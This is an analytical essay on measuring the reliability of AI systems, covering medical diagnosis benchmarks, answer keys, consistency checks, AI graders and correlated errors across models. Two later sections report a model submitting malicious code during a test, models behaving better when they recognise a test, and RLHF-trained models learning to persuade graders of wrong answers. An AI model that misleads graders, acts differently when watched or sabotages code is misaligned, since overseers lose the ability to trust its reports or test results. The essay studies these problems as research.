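The traveller wants to know how likely the app is to be right about her mole. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, addresses this version of the reference class question. Reliabilists usually measure a process over everything it might be applied to. Buijsman points out that almost every machine learning system is unreliable by that standard. One vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet it seems reasonable to believe such a model when it reports an upright bus.

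Buijsman concludes that reliability should cover a smaller range of cases, restricted by content and then by input. To judge the verdict "harmless", we should look at the cases where the app said "harmless" or should have, and among those, only at photographs similar to the traveller's.

The restriction by content matters a great deal. Suppose 100 of the app's 2,000 test photographs showed a melanoma, and the app gave the following verdicts.

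| | App says "harmless" | App says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 harmless moles | 1,840 | 60 |
| 100 melanomas | 40 | 60 |

The app was right about 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs, or 95%. Its "harmless" verdicts were right 97.9% of the time and its "dangerous" verdicts only half the time, and it missed 40% of the melanomas. A traveller who knew only the overall accuracy would not know these other rates.

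Restricting the test to similar inputs soon leaves few photographs. If only 40 of the 2,000 showed skin like the traveller's, and the app was right about 38 of them, its accuracy is still 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 99%. Somebody must also decide what counts as similar. Buijsman suggests measuring the distance between inputs, for example by comparing their pixels, and allowing only plausible changes. But a ruler beside the mole changes few pixels and may change the app's verdict, while a different camera changes nearly all of them and may make no difference. People who know about skin and cameras have to choose the measure, just as people with relevant knowledge had to choose the reference class for a doctor's opinion.

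Accuracy on similar inputs can also stop being good evidence because the world changes. Buijsman's example is software that predicted product demand accurately until the covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Shops could not have known from an old test score that the predictions were about to fail.

Scientists often want answers about things that are unlike anything in the test. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, notes that AlphaFold 3, a successor to the protein-folding system AlphaFold2, has produced detailed molecular structures where none exist. He thinks scientists can still use it reliably if they build known theory into its training and screen out the predictions most likely to be wrong. Screening is more useful to a biologist than an average accuracy score because it shows which predictions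 to doubt. But biologists also have to check how accurate the screening is, and they again do this with molecules whose structures are already known.

### A medical test with a good answer key

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then names a disease. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

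*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the diagnosis in each published article as the answer key. Hospital doctors had made those diagnoses, usually with the help of biopsies or laboratory tests. Readers still take the diagnoses on trust, but few answer keys have as much physical evidence behind them.

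AI systems did much of the remaining work. In the earlier version, one model had the case file and answered questions about the patient. If someone asked for a test that the article didn't mention, the model made up a result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and objected to eight. Inventing results was a sensible way to avoid giving hints, but it made the simulation depend on the published diagnosis. If that diagnosis had been wrong, the invented results would still have fitted the article, and a doctor who suspected the right one might have received results that contradicted her. The comparison between physicians and MAI-DxO is still fair, because both faced the same invented results.

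OpenAI's o3 marked the diagnoses, and MAI-DxO itself ran on o3 in the main experiment, which is a reason to distrust the marks. Nori and colleagues therefore had physicians mark 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 by humans. The physicians disagreed with o3 about only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict. So the marking looks sound, and it probably didn't create the gap between 83% and 36%.

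The 83% comes from patients whose cases were difficult enough for a journal to publish and whose doctors eventually identified the illness. It leaves out people who turned out to have nothing wrong and people whose illness was never identified. This omission matters most for false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people at a clinic have a rare disease, and the system recognises it in 83% of them but also reports it in 5% of the others. About 58 people will receive the diagnosis, and only eight of them will have the disease. The published cases can't show whether the 5% guess is too high or too low, because nearly all of those patients had something unusual.

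The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary patients, and the system did well on those too. EconoTimes adds that the physicians worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would call in, and that the simulations didn't measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study in Boston in which researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' assessments. If the two disagree, the researchers will need to follow the patients long enough to find out which assessment was right.

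### Training on what graders accept

An answer key can be used to train a system as well as to test it. A model produces answers, a grader marks them, and training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. Suppose one model reports what is true, while another reports what its graders will believe. On every question where the graders know the truth, the two models give the same answer and get the same mark, so the marks can't show which is which. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes this as a central difficulty in getting a model to report what it knows.

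This is the brother's hypothesis, "reliable only where checkable", in a form that training can produce. Ordinary checks on people left its odds against "reliable everywhere" unchanged, but the marks used to train a model can favour it. Suppose graders mark 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 50 of the questions. A model that always reports the truth will get 950 marks, while one that reports what graders believe will get all 1,000. Training then pushes the model towards the second policy, more strongly on subjects where graders are more often wrong.

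Simplicity is a much weaker objection to the brother's hypothesis for a language model than for a human speaker. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that models trained on text inherit patterns of testimony, so they have already learned a good deal about what people tend to say and accept. Reynolds predicts that training on people's preferences will make a model's conversation fit better before it makes the model more answerable to the facts.

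An experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues fits that prediction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), they trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming tasks. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. The time limit was part of the reason, but graders with unlimited time would have much the same trouble with questions they had no way to settle.

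One hope is that a model trained only on questions people can mark correctly will also be accurate on questions they can't. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six collections by how thousands of models had done on them, which gives a finer scale than people's opinions of difficulty. Neither training on easy questions nor training on hard ones consistently improved results across the whole range of difficulty.

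In 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave fourteen models the medical tests with and without answer choices. Without the choices, the two models with extra medical training lost 40.0 and 37.6 points, more than any of the others and above the average of 31.3. Their extra knowledge seems to have carried over poorly to open questions. But two models are a small sample, and on MedBullets alone one of them lost only about as much as the average model.

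All these experiments used hard questions with known answers, because nobody could have measured the results without them. Like the traveller's harder checks, the experiments can't show whether the pattern holds for questions that nobody can check.

### Models that recognise a test

A speaker who expects to be checked has a reason to be careful that may not apply at other times, and some models can tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute examined this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), after the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks therefore doesn't show whether the models had improved or behaved well because they recognised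 the test.

Recognising a test affects a model's conduct more than its knowledge. A model that recognises a licensing exam still has to know the answers, so recognition probably does not inflate the medical scores much. The worry is greater for questions where a model might know the answer and not give it, such as whether its own code contains a fault. Its answers to such questions during a test may not be representative of its answers in use. Unexpected checks were the most informative for a human speaker, but they are hard to arrange for a model that looks for signs of a test.

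### Consistency instead of a key

Testers can detect errors without an answer key by looking for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this method to chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his record.

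Contradictions put a lower limit on a system's error rate. Suppose testers ask a system 500 yes-or-no questions, then ask the opposite of each, and it contradicts itself on 40 of the pairs. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 40 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, or 4%. The true error rate could be anywhere above that, because a system can also be wrong on both questions in a pair without contradicting itself.

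Consistency is useful evidence that a system's forecasts are accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured how much money someone could make by betting against a forecaster's contradictions. If it gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1. Forecasters that were harder to exploit tended to be more accurate once the results were known. But the researchers found this link using questions whose answers eventually became known. Consistency would also become weaker evidence if developers trained their models to be consistent, since a model can remove a contradiction by changing the right answer to match the wrong one.

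Repeating a question is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined science questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong option. Their average confidence scores for these answers were still high, at about 0.85 out of 1 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models.

### AI systems as graders

Grading is easy for an AI with an answer key, because it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Claude Sonnet 5 did this well in the medical tests. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts they checked, and that the model accepted 119 of 120 paraphrased questions and rejected all 156 mismatched ones.

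Without an answer key, the grader has to know the answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) compared AI graders with human experts on 1,200 answers. The AI graders did much worse on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves. A small model given correct answers written by humans agreed with the experts more closely than a much stronger model given answers written by AI. For difficult questions, most of the effort in grading still goes into writing the key.

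When a grader has no answer key, the score it gives a system measures how often their answers agree. Suppose the system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the grader would answer 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, the grader will approve 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the system's answers, which is less than the 95% that are correct. If the grader is a copy of the system, it will approve 100%. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

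A panel of graders helps only as far as their errors differ. If every pair of n graders has errors with a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives its main finding in the title, and by this formula nine judges would be worth two if r were about 0.44. Forecasts can be worse. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a million models would be worth only 1.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an upset surprises everyone, but human forecasters face the same upsets and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

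### When models agree

The traveller could use agreement between sources to estimate their accuracy without visiting a museum, provided that their errors were independent. There is strong evidence that language models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. On the test of Colombian law, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

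*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often models are wrong on the same questions from how often they then give the same wrong answer, which these figures can conflate. Both affect how strongly agreement between models supports an answer. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four choices. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong choices, an answer they agree on has a 99.6% chance of being right. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. An answer they agree on then has a 95% chance of being right, which still halves the 10% risk of error from relying on one model.

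Voting therefore gains very little. On Colombian law, a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. On the medical tests, a vote among twelve models scored 88.0%, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%. Even the best committee that Nananukul and Kejriwal could pick after seeing the results reached only 89.4%.

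Models make the same mistakes partly because they learn from much of the same text, which includes a large part of what people have written. If most books repeat a legend about Hannibal, most models will probably repeat it too, and asking another model will add no evidence. The method for estimating accuracy from agreement would then overstate how accurate the models are.

Sometimes every model misses the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or about 3%, far more than the average correlation between pairs of them would predict. In the medical tests, twelve models all missed 107 of 3,076 questions, or 3.5%. In these cases the models may share a mistake, or the answer key may be wrong, since errors in answer keys were at least that common in some older tests. Nananukul and Kejriwal singled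 out the missed questions on which at least eight of the twelve models had agreed on the same answer. Someone has to check the medical evidence to find out whether the models or the key were right.
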